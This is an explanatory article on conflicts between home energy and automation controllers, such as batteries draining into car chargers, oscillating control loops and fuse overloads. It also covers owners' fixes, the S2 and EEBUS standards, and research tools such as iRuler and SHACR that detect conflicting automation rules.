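Two batteries can get stuck in the same way. In *Victron Multiplus II, legacy AIO system and charging/discharging loops*, an owner posting as image6255 describes a Victron battery system beside an older all-in-one unit from another maker. When someone turns on the oven, both discharge to supply it. When the oven goes off, power briefly flows out to the grid, and the older unit starts charging. The Victron system keeps discharging, so it charges the older unit's battery. The clamp reads about zero, which is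 the target for both controllers, so neither makes a correction. Tesla rates the Powerwall 2 at 90% round-trip efficiency. If the older unit were as efficient, about a tenth of the energy passed through its battery would be lost.

### Two controllers that correct the same error

The diverter and the battery climbed because their targets differed. Two controllers with identical targets can also become unstable if both correct the same error at the same time.

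Let *e* be the error, the difference between the grid reading and the target. At each step, a controller changes its device's power by *k* times the error, where *k* is the controller's gain. With a gain of 1, a controller removes the whole error in one step. With a gain of 1.2, perhaps because its clamp reads a fifth too high, it overshoots by a fifth and then corrects the overshoot.

A single controller with gain *k* multiplies the error by (1 − *k*) at each step. For a gain of 1.2, the factor is −0.2, so an error of 1,000 W becomes −200 W, then 40 W, and soon disappears. If two controllers both respond to the same error reading, they multiply it by (1 − *k*₁ − *k*₂). With both gains at 1.2, the factor is 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so the error changes sign and grows by 40% at each step.

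This calculation assumes that the controllers update simultaneously, each taking a reading before the other's correction shows up at the clamp. If they act in turn, each responds to what the other has already done, and a full round multiplies the error by (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂) = (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04, which leaves a smaller error than one controller alone. The table gives the error in watts after each round, with positive numbers for power drawn from the grid.

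| Round | One controller | Two at the same time | Two in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | −200 | −1,400 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 1,960 | 2 |
| 3 | −8 | −2,744 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3,842 | 0 |

In practice, the error would stop growing when the devices reached their maximum power, and they would then swing between their limits. The swings can continue even if neither gain exceeds 1. Two controllers with gains of exactly 1 would each correct the error fully if acting alone, but together they multiply it by −1, so the reading swings between 1,000 W in and 1,000 W out indefinitely.

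The fault is intermittent because it depends on timing. Suppose one controller updates every 10 seconds and the other every 10.1 seconds, and a correction takes one second to show at the clamp. The updates coincide about every 17 minutes. For about 200 seconds around that point, they fall within a second of each other and are effectively simultaneous. That lasts about 20 rounds, enough to turn an error of 10 W into a swing between the devices' limits. For the other 13 minutes or so, the controllers take turns and the swings stop, so an electrician who watched for ten minutes could easily find nothing wrong.

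Real products ramp their power gradually and filter their readings, so the model explains how the fault arises but doesn't predict what a particular pair will do. Two sources describe this kind of behaviour. myenergi's hybrid guide mentions systems that cycle between charging the battery and diverting the surplus as their controls respond to each other. LF Energy's *Interoperability of Technologies Behind the Meter* (2026), the record of a talk by Jorrit Nutma of the Dutch research organisation TNO and Nicolas Höning of the energy software company Seita, describes a heat pump and a car charger that both obey a limit on the grid connection. If the house is 1 kW over the limit, both cut 1 kW. That leaves 1 kW to spare, so both take it back.

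Vendors could avoid this by choosing lower gains. Simultaneous updates are stable as long as the gains add up to less than 2, so three equal controllers would each need a gain below 0.67. But a controller with a low gain corrects errors slowly. At 0.3, a controller acting alone needs nine steps to bring an error of 1,000 W below 50 W, and the house buys or gives away power in the meantime. A vendor also cannot know how many other controllers the house will contain.

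### Three devices in the cheapest hour

A 60 A main fuse on a 230 V supply can carry 13.8 kW (60 A × 230 V). Suppose a house has a car charger that draws 7.4 kW, a battery that charges at 5 kW and a heat pump that draws 3 kW. All three controllers receive the same hourly electricity prices.

Any two of the devices can run together without overloading the main fuse. The car and the battery draw 12.4 kW, the car and the heat pump 10.4 kW, and the battery and the heat pump 8 kW. All three together draw 15.4 kW, or 67 A, which exceeds the fuse's rating even with no other appliances running. Each controller has correctly chosen the cheapest hour, and an installer who checked each new device against any one of the others would have found no problem.

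A 12% overload may not blow the fuse immediately, but it heats the fuse and the supply cable while it lasts. If the fuse blows, the whole house loses power, including the other vendors' equipment.

LF Energy describes the same conflict and points out that no device's logic is wrong. The conflict should become more common as more equipment follows prices. *Stromspeicher-Inspektion 2026* (Orth, Meissner and Weniger, 2026) reports that many makers of home batteries now sell energy-management software, marketed as AI, that charges the battery from the grid when prices are low. *Residential Flexibility* (Pellis and Smakman, 2025) reports that about 5% of households in the Netherlands had a contract with changing prices in November 2024. Better price forecasts would not help, because they would lead all three controllers to the same hour more reliably. A rule that moves each device to the second-cheapest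 hour after an overload would not help either, because all three would move together.

### What owners' reports can establish

Much of the evidence from real houses comes from owners' posts asking for help. Simon, a homeowner on an electricians' forum, had a Moixa battery and a Solic 200 diverter with their clamps on the same cable. The post describes a feedback loop that builds until the battery is "flat out heating the water", even when there is spare solar power. In *How can I stop my Eddi from using the batteries*, the owner of a SolaX battery describes a similar drain and considers a Home Assistant routine that would stop the diverter whenever the battery discharges quickly.

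Reports like these show that a combination of products has caused trouble in at least one house. They often include details that a maker's test would miss, such as where an electrician put a clamp. Simon's description of power building up fits the climb caused by different targets better than it fits a diverter that reacts first. But the post gives no readings over time and doesn't mention the battery's target, so this explanation remains an inference. A minute of power readings from both devices would help settle it, because in a climb the heater's power and the battery's output would rise together in small steps.

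Like the Home Assistant discussions, these posts can't show how common a conflict is. The Victron case may be rare, since another user in that thread had never come across an all-in-one unit combined with Victron storage. Home batteries emptying into cars are probably a common problem. Two charger makers have written guides about it, and a reader of an owners' guide on the energy supplier OVO's forum said it comes up regularly.

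Manufacturers' guides are better evidence that a fault recurs, but manufacturers have an interest in defending their own products. myenergi, which makes chargers, blames the battery for discharging, but a battery manufacturer could blame the same event on the charger drawing power.

### Repairs that leave the controllers separate

Most fixes that owners can make today change what one controller measures or when it runs, and don't require the products to exchange messages. The table compares these fixes with a single energy manager, using the calculations from the four examples.

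| Repair | Battery empties into car | Battery heats water | Both overcorrect | Fuse overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export margin | Only during solar charging | Stops it | Sometimes helps | No help |
| Matched schedules | Stops it while they match | Little help | Little help | Can make it worse |
| Moved clamp or separate circuit | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Can make it worse |
| Load limiting by one device | No help | No help | No help | Stops it |
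| One energy manager | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |

**Margins** are free to install, and an owner can undo them in a minute. On the Zappi, myenergi combines the margin with a Minimum Green Level of 100%, which pauses charging when the surplus runs short. A single-phase charger needs about 1.4 kW to run, so with a 100 W margin the car starts charging only when the surplus reaches 1.5 kW. The margin doesn't affect a "boost", which charges the car regardless of the sun, so the battery then covers the load as it would without a margin.

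If the battery has its own cable to the fuse box, an electrician can add another clamp to that cable. The myenergi device can then detect when the battery is discharging and avoid using its power. This doesn't work for a hybrid system, because the panels and the battery share one inverter (the unit that converts their output for household use), and a clamp on its output can't distinguish solar power from stored energy.

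**Matched schedules** suit a household that occasionally charges its car from the grid. Most batteries have a mode that prevents discharge during a set period, and the owner can set the charger to the same period. If the battery also charges from the grid during those hours, it can't discharge into the car. But the battery and the car then draw 12.4 kW together, and starting the heat pump would overload the fuse. For this reason, myenergi calls load limiting essential in this arrangement. Schedules also stop matching when a supplier moves the charging session, as in Tequila's house.

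**Moving the battery's clamp** stops it from measuring the charger's draw. *A guide to preventing an EVSE (Electric Vehicle Supply Equipment) from discharging* (Peter E, 2025), the owners' guide on OVO's forum, recommends connecting the charger on the grid side of the battery's clamp. In Britain, electricians often do this with a Henley block, a connector that splits the supply after the meter. One branch feeds the charger and the other feeds the house, with the battery's clamp on the house branch only. The charger's own clamp stays before the split, so it still measures the whole property. In Australia, where rules do not permit Henley blocks, myenergi suggests running a separate circuit from the main switch.

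A reader of Peter E's guide found a cheaper solution. The charger, battery and panels were all in a detached garage at the end of a 30-metre cable, and rewiring them would have been expensive. Instead, the reader put a second clamp on the charger's cable, facing the other way, and spliced its wires into those of the battery's main clamp. The charger's current is now measured once in each direction, so it cancels out of the total. The job took about half an hour. Tequila got similar advice, which was to pass the charger's cable back through the existing clamp in the opposite direction so that the magnetic fields cancel.

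All these arrangements leave the battery's controller with incomplete data, so its app no longer includes the car in the household's consumption and may record solar power used by the car as exported. An inverter with an export limit may also hold back solar power that the car could have used, because power going to the charger looks like export.

Measuring only one branch matters most at the main fuse. Suppose the battery's controller also limits charging to protect the fuse. Its clamp is on the house branch, where it measures the battery and the heat pump at 8 kW. The controller calculates that 5.8 kW is free, but the car is drawing 7.4 kW on the other branch. Rewiring that fixes the problem in the first example can therefore disable a safeguard against the problem in the fourth.

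**Load limiting** works well when only one device does it and that device's current clamp measures the whole supply. In the cheapest hour, the battery and the heat pump use 8 kW, which leaves 5.8 kW for the car. The charger reduces its current from 32 A to 25 A, so the car receives 1.6 kWh less during that hour. If someone boils a 3 kW kettle, the charger drops to 2.8 kW until the water is hot. It can go down to about 1.4 kW before it has to stop. Adding a second device that limits its power in response to the same reading brings back the risk of overcorrection, so an installer who adds one should check whether load limiting can be switched off on the first.

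If changing the settings or wiring doesn't solve the problem, an owner can write another controller. The Victron owner asked the maker of the older unit for an option to disable charging on export, but the maker refused. The owner then wrote a rule in Home Assistant, but it reacted slowly because the older unit updated its cloud data only about every five minutes. A later version in Node-RED, a tool for building automations, reads a meter on the older unit directly. If the Victron battery is discharging at more than 100 W while the other is charging at more than 100 W, the rule limits the discharge to the difference between them for 15 seconds. This prevents the Victron battery from charging the older one, but preventing the reverse would require data that the older unit doesn't provide.

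A household can also buy everything from one company. myenergi recommends its own battery, the Libbi, to owners who want full control over how its other products use stored energy. Any conflict is then between one vendor's products, so that vendor can test for it, but the household depends on the same vendor for its next purchase as well.

### One energy manager

A home energy manager could resolve the problems in all four examples by coordinating the devices. In the first example, it would keep the battery from discharging while the car is plugged in. In the second and third, only the manager would respond to the grid reading, using one target and one gain, and it would divide the correction among the devices. In the fourth, it would schedule the devices during the cheap hours to keep the home within the 13.8 kW limit.

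This works only if the devices accept the manager's commands and stop trying to control the grid reading themselves. If the charger's solar mode stays on, the charger and the manager will both try to control it. The manager also has to exchange messages with every device, which is the purpose of two energy standards, S2 and EEBUS.

TNO developed S2, which European standards bodies approved in 2022 as EN 50491-12-2. S2 divides the work between two kinds of software. A resource manager represents one device and ideally comes from that device's manufacturer. It describes what the device could do, without technical details such as battery cell voltage. The customer energy manager collects these descriptions and chooses among the options, taking into account prices, grid limits and the other devices. The resident chooses the overall strategy (Nutma, 2025, *Smart Energy Research @ TNO*).

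In the cheapest hour, the charger's resource manager might report that the charger can draw from 1.4 to 7.4 kW, as long as the car is ready by seven. The battery's manager might report that the battery can take up to 5 kW, and the heat pump's that it can draw 3 kW now or in an hour. The energy manager could run all three at once by limiting the battery to 3.4 kW, or it could delay the heat pump and keep some power in reserve for the kettle. TNO's *Transition to a flexible energy grid* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the car charges more slowly when the heat pump needs more power.

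Under S2, the device remains responsible for safety and comfort and can ignore an instruction, so a heat pump would not have to let the house freeze because electricity was expensive. This division is sensible, but it means the energy manager has to monitor the main cable and cannot rely on devices to follow its plan.

EEBUS comes from a non-profit association of manufacturers and energy companies. It is organised around tasks such as limiting how much power a device or house may draw, reporting consumption and protecting a supply from overload. Hallak (2026), in *EEBUS Update*, gives an example of overload protection with France's Linky smart meter. The software divides the household's contracted power among the three phases of the supply, subtracts the present load on each phase and divides the result by the voltage. With 12 kVA contracted and 2,700 VA in use on one phase, that phase has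 (4,000 − 2,700) ÷ 230, or about 5.7 A, available. The charger then reduces the car's current so that no phase exceeds its share.

According to ElaadNL (2026), a Dutch research centre for smart charging, the EEBUS function for limiting power also includes a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows the connection still works. ElaadNL expects devices to have a fallback for when communication is lost. Without one, a failed router could leave the car and the battery drawing full power with nothing coordinating them.

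A power limit protects the supply, but it wouldn't stop the battery from emptying into the car. Discharging the battery even helps the house stay under the limit, because the car then draws less from the grid. With S2, the battery can also report its stored energy, so an energy manager can decide to keep it for the morning. Nutma argues that separating a device's abilities from particular tasks also makes S2 better suited to future uses. This is the view of the standard's developer, TNO, but the reasoning holds for the cases above. The advantage of EEBUS is that a manufacturer can implement one well-defined task and sell the product.

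### How far the standards have spread

Pellis and Smakman interviewed Dutch companies and associations for their March 2025 report. Ten of the companies chose their own protocols for communicating with devices. Seven of these used a form of Modbus, an older general-purpose protocol whose details vary by manufacturer, while one used S2 and none used EEBUS. Three considered S2 promising, and four considered EEBUS promising. The interviews identified 26 protocols and methods, and a supplier of energy managers had to support ten or more to reach most devices. Ten companies in one country are a small sample, but the result explains why a household could not expect a new battery and an existing charger to share a standard.

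By June 2026, the Dutch had narrowed the choice of protocols for use inside the home. ElaadNL's *Interoperability for HEMS and smart devices* (2026) selects four: EEBUS, S2, the charger protocol OCPP, and Matter, which now includes energy functions. Energy managers should support all four, and each device should support at least one. Companies have begun writing open-source software for these protocols and have held a first joint test event. ElaadNL still describes the market as fragmented and expects many existing devices to need converters from Modbus.

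S2 is mostly at the pilot stage. Höning described two heat pump projects in which his company used the standard and so didn't have to write a separate integration for each device. He also called adoption a "chicken and egg" problem, because makers of devices and makers of energy managers each have little reason to start until the other does. iTeh Standards' *EN 50491-12-2:2022* (2022) notes that developers must define the message formats and security separately. TNO and others have been writing an open-source communication layer to fill this gap.

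EEBUS is further along, largely because of German law. Since January 2024, devices such as heat pumps and car chargers that draw more than 4.2 kW have had to let the grid operator reduce their power when the local grid is overloaded. Their owners get €110 to €190 a year in return. The German technical body for power grids recommends EEBUS as the minimum standard for these commands. In September 2026, the smart-meter company PPC (2026) became the first to complete the new EEBUS certification. In October it announced that thirteen partner companies had passed tests with its equipment.

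These tests concentrated on connecting the products and delivering control commands reliably. A product that supports EEBUS may do little more than connect and follow such commands. EcoFlow, which makes home batteries, states in a technical note that it currently uses the protocol only to limit consumption. Many other devices have no digital interface, so PPC and a partner sell a converter that turns EEBUS commands into simple relay signals. A household could therefore own an EEBUS battery and an EEBUS charger that both follow the grid operator's commands, and still find the battery empty in the morning.

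The European Union also has a voluntary code of conduct for energy-smart appliances, whose first version builds on the EEBUS standards. It had almost 400 registered products in June 2026, according to *Introduction and status*, a page by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. ECOS, an environmental coalition that campaigns for S2, objects that the code covers only heat pumps and white goods. The Commission is preparing a second version that would add car chargers, batteries, solar inverters and energy managers. Until then, the code does not cover the charger or the battery in any of the four examples.

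## Checking for conflicts before products are switched on

The owners of the batteries and diverters discovered the conflicts between their devices after an electrician had wired everything in. A program can find many conflicts earlier if it has every controller's rules and a record of how each device affects the room. Researchers have been building such programs for about twenty years. They all require someone to be able to read the rules, which is harder in a home with several vendors.

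### The steps of a check

On a hot afternoon, an air conditioner set to start at 26 °C conflicts with a window set to open at the same temperature. To catch this in advance, someone first has to collect the rules from every controller, including settings that work like rules, such as the window's opening temperature. Home Assistant can keep its automations as text that an owner can copy. If a rule appears only on an app's screen, the owner has to type it in.

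The next step is to translate the rules into one form. Wang, Datta and colleagues (2019), in *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, use a form in which each rule has a trigger and one or more actions. The trigger is an event, sometimes with a limit on its value. Each action names a device and a command and can have its own condition. The two rules of the hot afternoon then look like this:

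- living_room.temperature ≥ 26 → air_conditioner.set_temperature(23)
- living_room.temperature ≥ 26 → window.open()

Both rules must use the same name for the room, even if one app calls it "Lounge".

The third step is to record which environmental variables each device changes, including side effects such as the movement of an opening window. Wang and colleagues treat the temperatures of the bedroom and the living room as separate variables, so a bedroom window doesn't count as interfering with the living-room air conditioner. If a device has no recorded location, their program assigns the device to a common zone, where it can appear to affect devices at the other end of the house.

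The program can then search for contradictions and chains, and should report them in terms a resident can act on. For example, it might say, "When the living room reaches 26 °C, the air conditioner starts and the window opens. Keep the window shut while the air conditioner is running?" A message such as "Rules 14 and 31 conflict on env.temperature" would be accurate but not much help.

### What counts as a conflict

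A program that checks for conflicts needs an exact definition of them. In *Modeling and Detecting Feature Interactions among Integrated Services of Home Network Systems*, Igaki and Nakamura (2010) distinguish two kinds of interaction. In an appliance interaction, two commands conflict on the same appliance, while in an environment interaction, they conflict indirectly, through the environment.

Igaki's earlier dissertation, *Developing Integrated Services of Networked Home Appliances* (2005), gives the exact conditions. Each appliance has properties, such as its power and its temperature setting. Each call has a precondition, which must be true before the call can run, and a postcondition, which is true afterwards. For the call that sets an air conditioner's temperature, the precondition is that the power is on, and the postcondition is that the setting equals the number in the call.

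Two calls *m* and *n* from different services cause an **appliance interaction** if, for some property of the appliance they share:

- Post(*m*) and Post(*n*) cannot both be true, or
- Post(*m*) and Pre(*n*) cannot both be true.

Suppose a hub sets the air conditioner to 21 °C while a load controller sets it to 26 °C. It cannot be set to both, so the first condition applies. If the load controller turns the air conditioner off instead, the second condition applies, because the hub's command works only when the power is on.

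For environment interactions, let *R*(*m*) be the set of environmental variables that a call reads and *W*(*m*) the set that it changes. Calls *m* and *n* on two different appliances cause an **environment interaction** if:

- *W*(*m*) ∩ *W*(*n*) ≠ ∅, meaning that both change the same variable, or
- *R*(*m*) ∩ *W*(*n*) ≠ ∅, meaning that one reads a variable that the other changes.

Igaki's example home has a blind but no motorised window, though a window fits the same pattern. Setting the air conditioner and opening the window both change the temperature, so the two calls cause an environment interaction. A thermometer in the same room meets the second condition for an interaction, because it reads the temperature that the window changes.

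These conditions don't depend on the direction of a change. On a cool evening, an open window helps the air conditioner, but the pair still counts as an interaction. Closing the window also changes the temperature, so a program using these conditions would warn about closing it even when that solves the problem.

Igaki's case study also shows that a check can flag interactions that may not be problems. It checked seven services that used ten appliances and found 43 appliance interactions and 24 environment interactions. Thirty-five of the appliance interactions involve a sleep service that turns everything off when the user goes to bed or leaves, though someone going to bed usually wants the television off. One of the environment interactions is between closing the blind for a film and turning the light down to zero for the night, although both make the room darker.

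Ikegami, Inada and colleagues acknowledged in *Redefining Environment Feature Interactions in Home Network System* (2011) that the earlier definitions "overestimate many acceptable cases". Their revision records how much each operation changes the environment and what the user requires from each service. An interaction then counts only if using the services together leaves one of those requirements unmet.

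Inada, Igaki and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Service Chains and Feature Interactions in Sensor-Driven Home Network Services*, applied a similar idea to chains, in which one service triggers another. In their example, a film service dims a lamp from level 8 to level 1, which lowers the room from 800 lux to 100 lux. A second service turns the lamp up to level 10 whenever an occupied room falls below 200 lux, which brings the room to 1,000 lux. The result is 900 lux above the level the film service had set. This exceeds the researchers' chosen limit of 500 lux, so the program reports a harmful chain.

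Among the 42 ordered pairs of seven services, the program found 11 chains and classed six as harmful. In one of the six, the heating starts below 14 °C and has a target of 28 °C, but a cooling service starts above 25 °C. In another, an energy-saving service turns everything off in an empty room, and the falling temperature starts the heating again. In one harmless chain, a lamp pushes electricity use over a limit and triggers an energy-saving service.

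Which chains count as harmful depends on the chosen limits. The temperature limit was 2 °C, so the six harmful chains included one that lowers a heating setting from 28 °C to 25 °C to save electricity. With a limit of 4 °C, it would have counted as harmless, and Inada and colleagues concede that a user might accept it. They suggest starting with low limits and letting the household mark each warning as acceptable or not. That would adapt the check to the household, but it would also produce the most warnings at the beginning, when the household has the least reason to trust it.

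### Three ways to search

The simplest method is to compare rules directly, looking for opposite commands to the same device. This can also detect when one rule would trigger another, if both name the device that connects them. Ozmen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities*, give the example of one app that turns on the lights when it detects smoke and another that locks the door when the lights come on. Together, they would lock the door during a fire. A program can find this from the text of the rules alone because both mention the lights.

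Comparing rules directly cannot detect that a heater and a window both affect room temperature, and it can mistake sensible pairs of rules for contradictions. Marghalani and colleagues rebuilt two programs that compare rules this way, working from their published descriptions. Both programs raised false warnings about the same 14 rules. Some belonged to pairs that can never apply at the same time, such as one rule that turns a plant light on below 200 lux and another that turns it off above 800 lux. Others were deliberate exceptions, such as a rule that unlocks a door when a smoke alarm goes off, even though another rule keeps it locked.

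Model checking is an exhaustive search of the states that a system can reach. A state describes the whole house at one moment, for instance "room at 22 °C, heater on, window open". The program starts from one state, works out everything that could happen next, and continues from each result. For the earlier heater and window, with the heater on throughout and ten minutes per step, the search would follow this path:

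22 °C, open → 21 °C, open → 20 °C, open → 19 °C, shut → 20 °C, shut → 21 °C, shut → 22 °C, open

The last state matches the first, so the program has found the hourly loop. It has also found the temperatures at which the window moves, which the owner needs for the repair.

The search depends on accurate figures. iRuler, the program that Wang and colleagues built, assumes a rate of 1 if nobody has entered how quickly a device changes a variable. In the example, the open window cools the room twice as fast as the heater warms it. If a checker used a rate of 1 for both effects and added them together, they would cancel out, the room would stay at 22 °C, and the search would find no loop.

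The number of states also grows quickly with the number of devices. Ten devices that can be on or off have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion, before counting temperatures. iRuler reduces the work by using only the times and values that appear in the rules, and by stopping after a set number of steps. It doesn't fully model delays or continuous changes. Yu and Liu (2021) included delays, simultaneous rules and actions that last for some time, and found nine further types of troublesome interaction, which they confirmed on two commercial platforms. *SAFECHAIN* (Hsu, Chiang and Hsiao, 2019) rechecks the rules often instead of modelling the environment accurately.

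The third method builds a graph in which arrows connect rules, devices and environmental variables. An arrow runs from the heater to the temperature, another from the temperature to the window's rule, and so on back to the heater. A circle in the graph means that a loop is possible. Searching for circles is faster than trying every state of the house, but a graph without numbers doesn't show whether the loop would occur. If the owner repaired the loop by stopping the heater at 21 °C, the graph would still contain the circle.

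### How many published rules could conflict

IoTMon, which Wenbo Ding and Hongxin Hu published in 2018, was an early large-scale attempt to find ways that apps interact through their physical surroundings. It analysed 185 official apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform without running them, and found 162 hidden interactions of this kind. These are possible interactions among all 185, so a household with five of the apps might have several of these interactions or none.

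iRuler took its rules from IFTTT, a website where people connect devices and online services through rules called applets. In October 2018, Wang and colleagues collected 315,393 public applets. They first needed to know which actions could set off which triggers. If every action within a service could affect every trigger in that service, there would be 6,637 connections, many of them absurd, such as locking a door and thereby raising the humidity. Software that compared the written descriptions removed 72% of the false connections, at the cost of missing about 9% of the real ones.

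The rules each user has installed are private, so the researchers made up imaginary households. One method favoured popular applets, on the assumption that people are more likely to have them installed together. They tested sets of 2 to 60 rules, with 50 trials for each set size. In total, 66% of the sets contained at least one possible problem.

That figure is weak evidence of how often homes have conflicts. The most common problem was duplication, in which two rules lead to the same action. This matters if the action is a payment, but a second command to turn on a lamp has no effect. The researchers also couldn't see the applets' conditions and chosen values, so they assumed that an action that might set off a trigger always would. They would therefore count a heater as setting off a rule for rooms above 30 °C even if the heater stops at 20 °C.

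In another test, the researchers assumed that people who publish applets run all the ones they publish. Of those with at least ten rules, about one in five had a possible problem other than duplication. This figure is probably more informative than the 66%, though the researchers note that some people may not run all their applets at once.

Only 3.2% of the applets could trigger another through an environmental variable, compared with 64.8% through a direct connection. But IFTTT also handles email, calendars and social media, so the share among household rules could be quite different. One loop that iRuler found involved only a phone and a calendar. The first rule phoned the user whenever a new appointment appeared in the calendar, and the second added an appointment whenever the user missed a call, so each missed call would lead to another call.

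IoTMon and iRuler showed that rules published for others to use could interfere with each other. Neither study counted conflicts observed in homes. Estimating how often those occur would require the rules that actual households use and a record of what their devices did.

### From a vacuum to an unlocked door

SHACR, the 2026 program by Marghalani and colleagues, combines a graph with a language model. It imports rules written for Home Assistant and SmartThings and splits each one into its trigger, condition and action. The graph contains rooms, devices, what each device can do, the states that sensors report, and environmental variables. An arrow called AFFECTS points from something a device does to what it changes.

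In the case of the robot vacuum and the front door, the path through the graph is:

1. The "Robot Vacuum Daily Run" rule starts the vacuum.
2. An AFFECTS arrow connects the running vacuum to the hall sensor's "motion detected" state.
3. That state triggers the "Entrance Presence" rule, which marks somebody as present.
4. The presence mark triggers "Unlock on Presence", and because it is daytime, the front door unlocks.

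None of the three rules contains the AFFECTS arrow in the second step, so a program that compared only the text of the rules would find no link between the vacuum and the door.

A path like this isn't necessarily a conflict, because the last two steps do what the household wants when a resident walks through the hall. The formal definition therefore also requires the path to break a safety condition, such as the front door staying locked when no authorised person is present, and someone has to decide what those conditions are.

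SHACR uses Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 language model from Anthropic, to find conflicts in one apartment's part of the graph. Marghalani and colleagues describe this as deterministic graph traversal, but the language model identifies the conflicts, so it could miss a path that the graph contains. An earlier version used a fixed database query, which was stable but found only direct contradictions.

For each conflict, the model generates an explanation of the path and a suggested repair from a short list of permitted changes, such as adding a condition or adjusting a trigger. It is not allowed to delete a rule or invent a device. For the vacuum, a suitable repair would be to make "Entrance Presence" not respond to movement while the vacuum is running. The resident must approve the change. SHACR then updates only its own graph, so somebody still has to edit the rule in the vendor's app. The final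 check tests for opposing commands to a shared device, so it couldn't confirm that a repair to the vacuum chain had worked.

Marghalani and colleagues tested SHACR on 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments, with 88 of the rules labelled as part of a conflict. They measured the results with precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged rules that really are in conflict, and recall is the share of conflicting rules that the program flags. The F1 score combines the two:

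F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. With the graph, the program flagged 90 rules, 70 of them correctly. It should have flagged 88, so its precision was 70 ÷ 90 = 0.78 and its recall was 70 ÷ 88 = 0.80, which gives an F1 of 0.79.

| Method | Conflicting rules found (of 88) | Harmless rules flagged (of 115) | F1 |
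|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 42 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Model alone, seven examples | 53 | 19 | 0.66 |
| Model and graph | 70 | 20 | 0.79 |
| Model and graph, three examples | 79 | 20 | 0.84 |
| Model and graph, seven examples | 79 | 0 | 0.95 |

With the graph, the same model found 28 more conflicting rules and gave only six more false warnings. That is a large improvement, but the model's score without the graph, 0.59, was low, since a program that flagged all 203 rules would score 0.60. A newer model might do better from the text alone and guess that a vacuum will pass the hall sensor, but it still couldn't tell from the rules which plug powers the camera.

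The 0.95 needs more caution. Three of the seven examples given to the model showed a conflict, and the other four showed harmless rules. The researchers chose those four to match the kinds of false warning SHACR had given on the same 203 rules, then tested it on those rules again. They call the perfect precision "likely optimistic in the wild". The 0.79 is a better guide to how SHACR would do on new rules.

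Even that score comes from very simple homes. The apartments have an average of 2.9 rules each, just under the three needed for the vacuum chain. The inventory lists 190 devices, or 2.7 per apartment, while Zaidi and colleagues surveyed only people with at least four devices. The rules came from public repositories and platform documentation, and the researchers adapted some of them to fit the graph. They also made conflicts "deliberately sparse", so the 43% of rules in conflict doesn't show how common conflicts are in real homes.

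Marghalani and colleagues have published the labels but do not explain who decided which rules were in conflict, or whether a second person checked. Wang and colleagues had a second author review their labelled connections for 512 services, which turned up fewer than ten disagreements. The labels matter for SHACR because the graph may contain part of the answer. If the people who labelled the vacuum chain as a conflict also made sure the graph connected the vacuum to the hall sensor, the program had information that an ordinary household would not have known to enter.

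SHACR's results also varied by type of conflict. With the graph but no examples, it found 34 of 38 direct contradictions and 20 of 26 conflicts that depended on the home's physical arrangement. It found only 16 of 31 conflicts that arose through an environmental variable. The loop between the heater and the window is in this last group.

### What a check can miss

In a home with products from several vendors, the largest problem may be the rules that a checker cannot read. SHACR would need new software to import rules from Apple's and Google's platforms, and even then it would have only the rules that those platforms show. The export target inside a battery's controller may not appear in any app, and a load controller may choose its charging times on the day. Checking only some of the rules can still reveal conflicts among them, but a result of "no conflicts found" applies only to the rules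 checked. The checker's report should therefore list the controllers it left out.

The physical effects are also hard to obtain. Device documentation may explain that an air conditioner dries the air, but not that a particular vacuum crosses a particular hall. Ding, Hu and Cheng, two of whom had built IoTMon, later developed IoTSafe, which captures real physical interactions among devices. This requires running the devices, so part of the check has to wait until after installation. A household could do a simple version by running one device at a time and noting which sensor readings change. Testing twenty devices for ten minutes each would take three hours and twenty minutes. Some results would be out of date by winter, because an open window that warms a room in July cools it in January. Laboratory tests of real products could supply the effects that don't depend on the season or the floor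 plan.

False warnings are a nuisance even at a moderate rate. SHACR without examples flagged 20 of 115 harmless rules, or 17%. At that rate, a house with 60 harmless rules would get about ten false warnings, and the family might then dismiss a warning about the front door without reading it. Marghalani and colleagues suggest accepting more false warnings where a missed conflict could be dangerous, such as in the homes of elderly people. A program could also interrupt the resident only for locks, alarms and heating, and put possible conflicts over lamps in a list.

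A check also goes out of date whenever a manufacturer changes a device's logic or an assistant writes a new automation. Rechecking only the changed rules, as Marghalani and colleagues propose for large buildings, would make it practical to run a check each time someone saves an automation, but it wouldn't help when a manufacturer updates a device without announcing it.

A controller that learns from the household has no fixed rule for a program to check in advance. A thermostat might heat the bedroom at seven in September and at six by December, because the family has started getting up earlier. The program can still check the limits on what the controller may do. If the heating can never warm the room above 21 °C, it cannot by itself trigger a window set to open at 22 °C, whatever the thermostat has learned. But if the limits allow heating at any hour, the thermostat could start while someone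 is airing the room, and that conflict has to be settled when the command arrives.

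## Deciding between conflicting commands at run time

A coordinator can settle a conflict as it happens if every command passes through it on the way to a device. It can pass a command on, hold it until another controller has finished, or block it. Choosing which of several incompatible commands takes effect is called arbitration. The coordinator doesn't need access to any vendor's rules, so it avoids the main obstacle to checking for conflicts in advance. But it needs information on which device each command uses and how that device affects the room.

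### Locks on devices and rooms

Wilson, Magill and Kolberg (2005), in *An Online Approach for the Service Interaction Problem in Home Automation*, took their method from computer operating systems, which can lock a file while one program is changing it. In a home, a lock on a device or an environmental variable limits what other controllers may do to it. A lock that excluded all other controllers would stop two heaters from warming the same room, so they defined four types of lock.

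| Lock | Effect on other controllers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not shared | May not use or change it | An armed alarm locks movement |
| Shared, increase only | May only raise it | A heater locks temperature |
| Shared, decrease only | May only lower it | An air conditioner locks temperature |
| Shared, either direction | May change it if they also request this type | An opening window locks movement |

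A controller must lock a device before using it, and the device must then lock every variable it affects. The coordinator finds those variables in a database of device types. Two locks on the same variable can coexist only if both are of the same shared type.

Suppose the burglar alarm is armed and has locked movement as "not shared". When the house gets warm, the climate controller sends a command to open a window.

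1. The window is free, so the climate controller can lock it.
2. The air outside is cooler, so the window needs a decrease-only lock on temperature. Temperature is unlocked, so this is allowed too.
3. An opening window also causes movement, which the alarm has locked.
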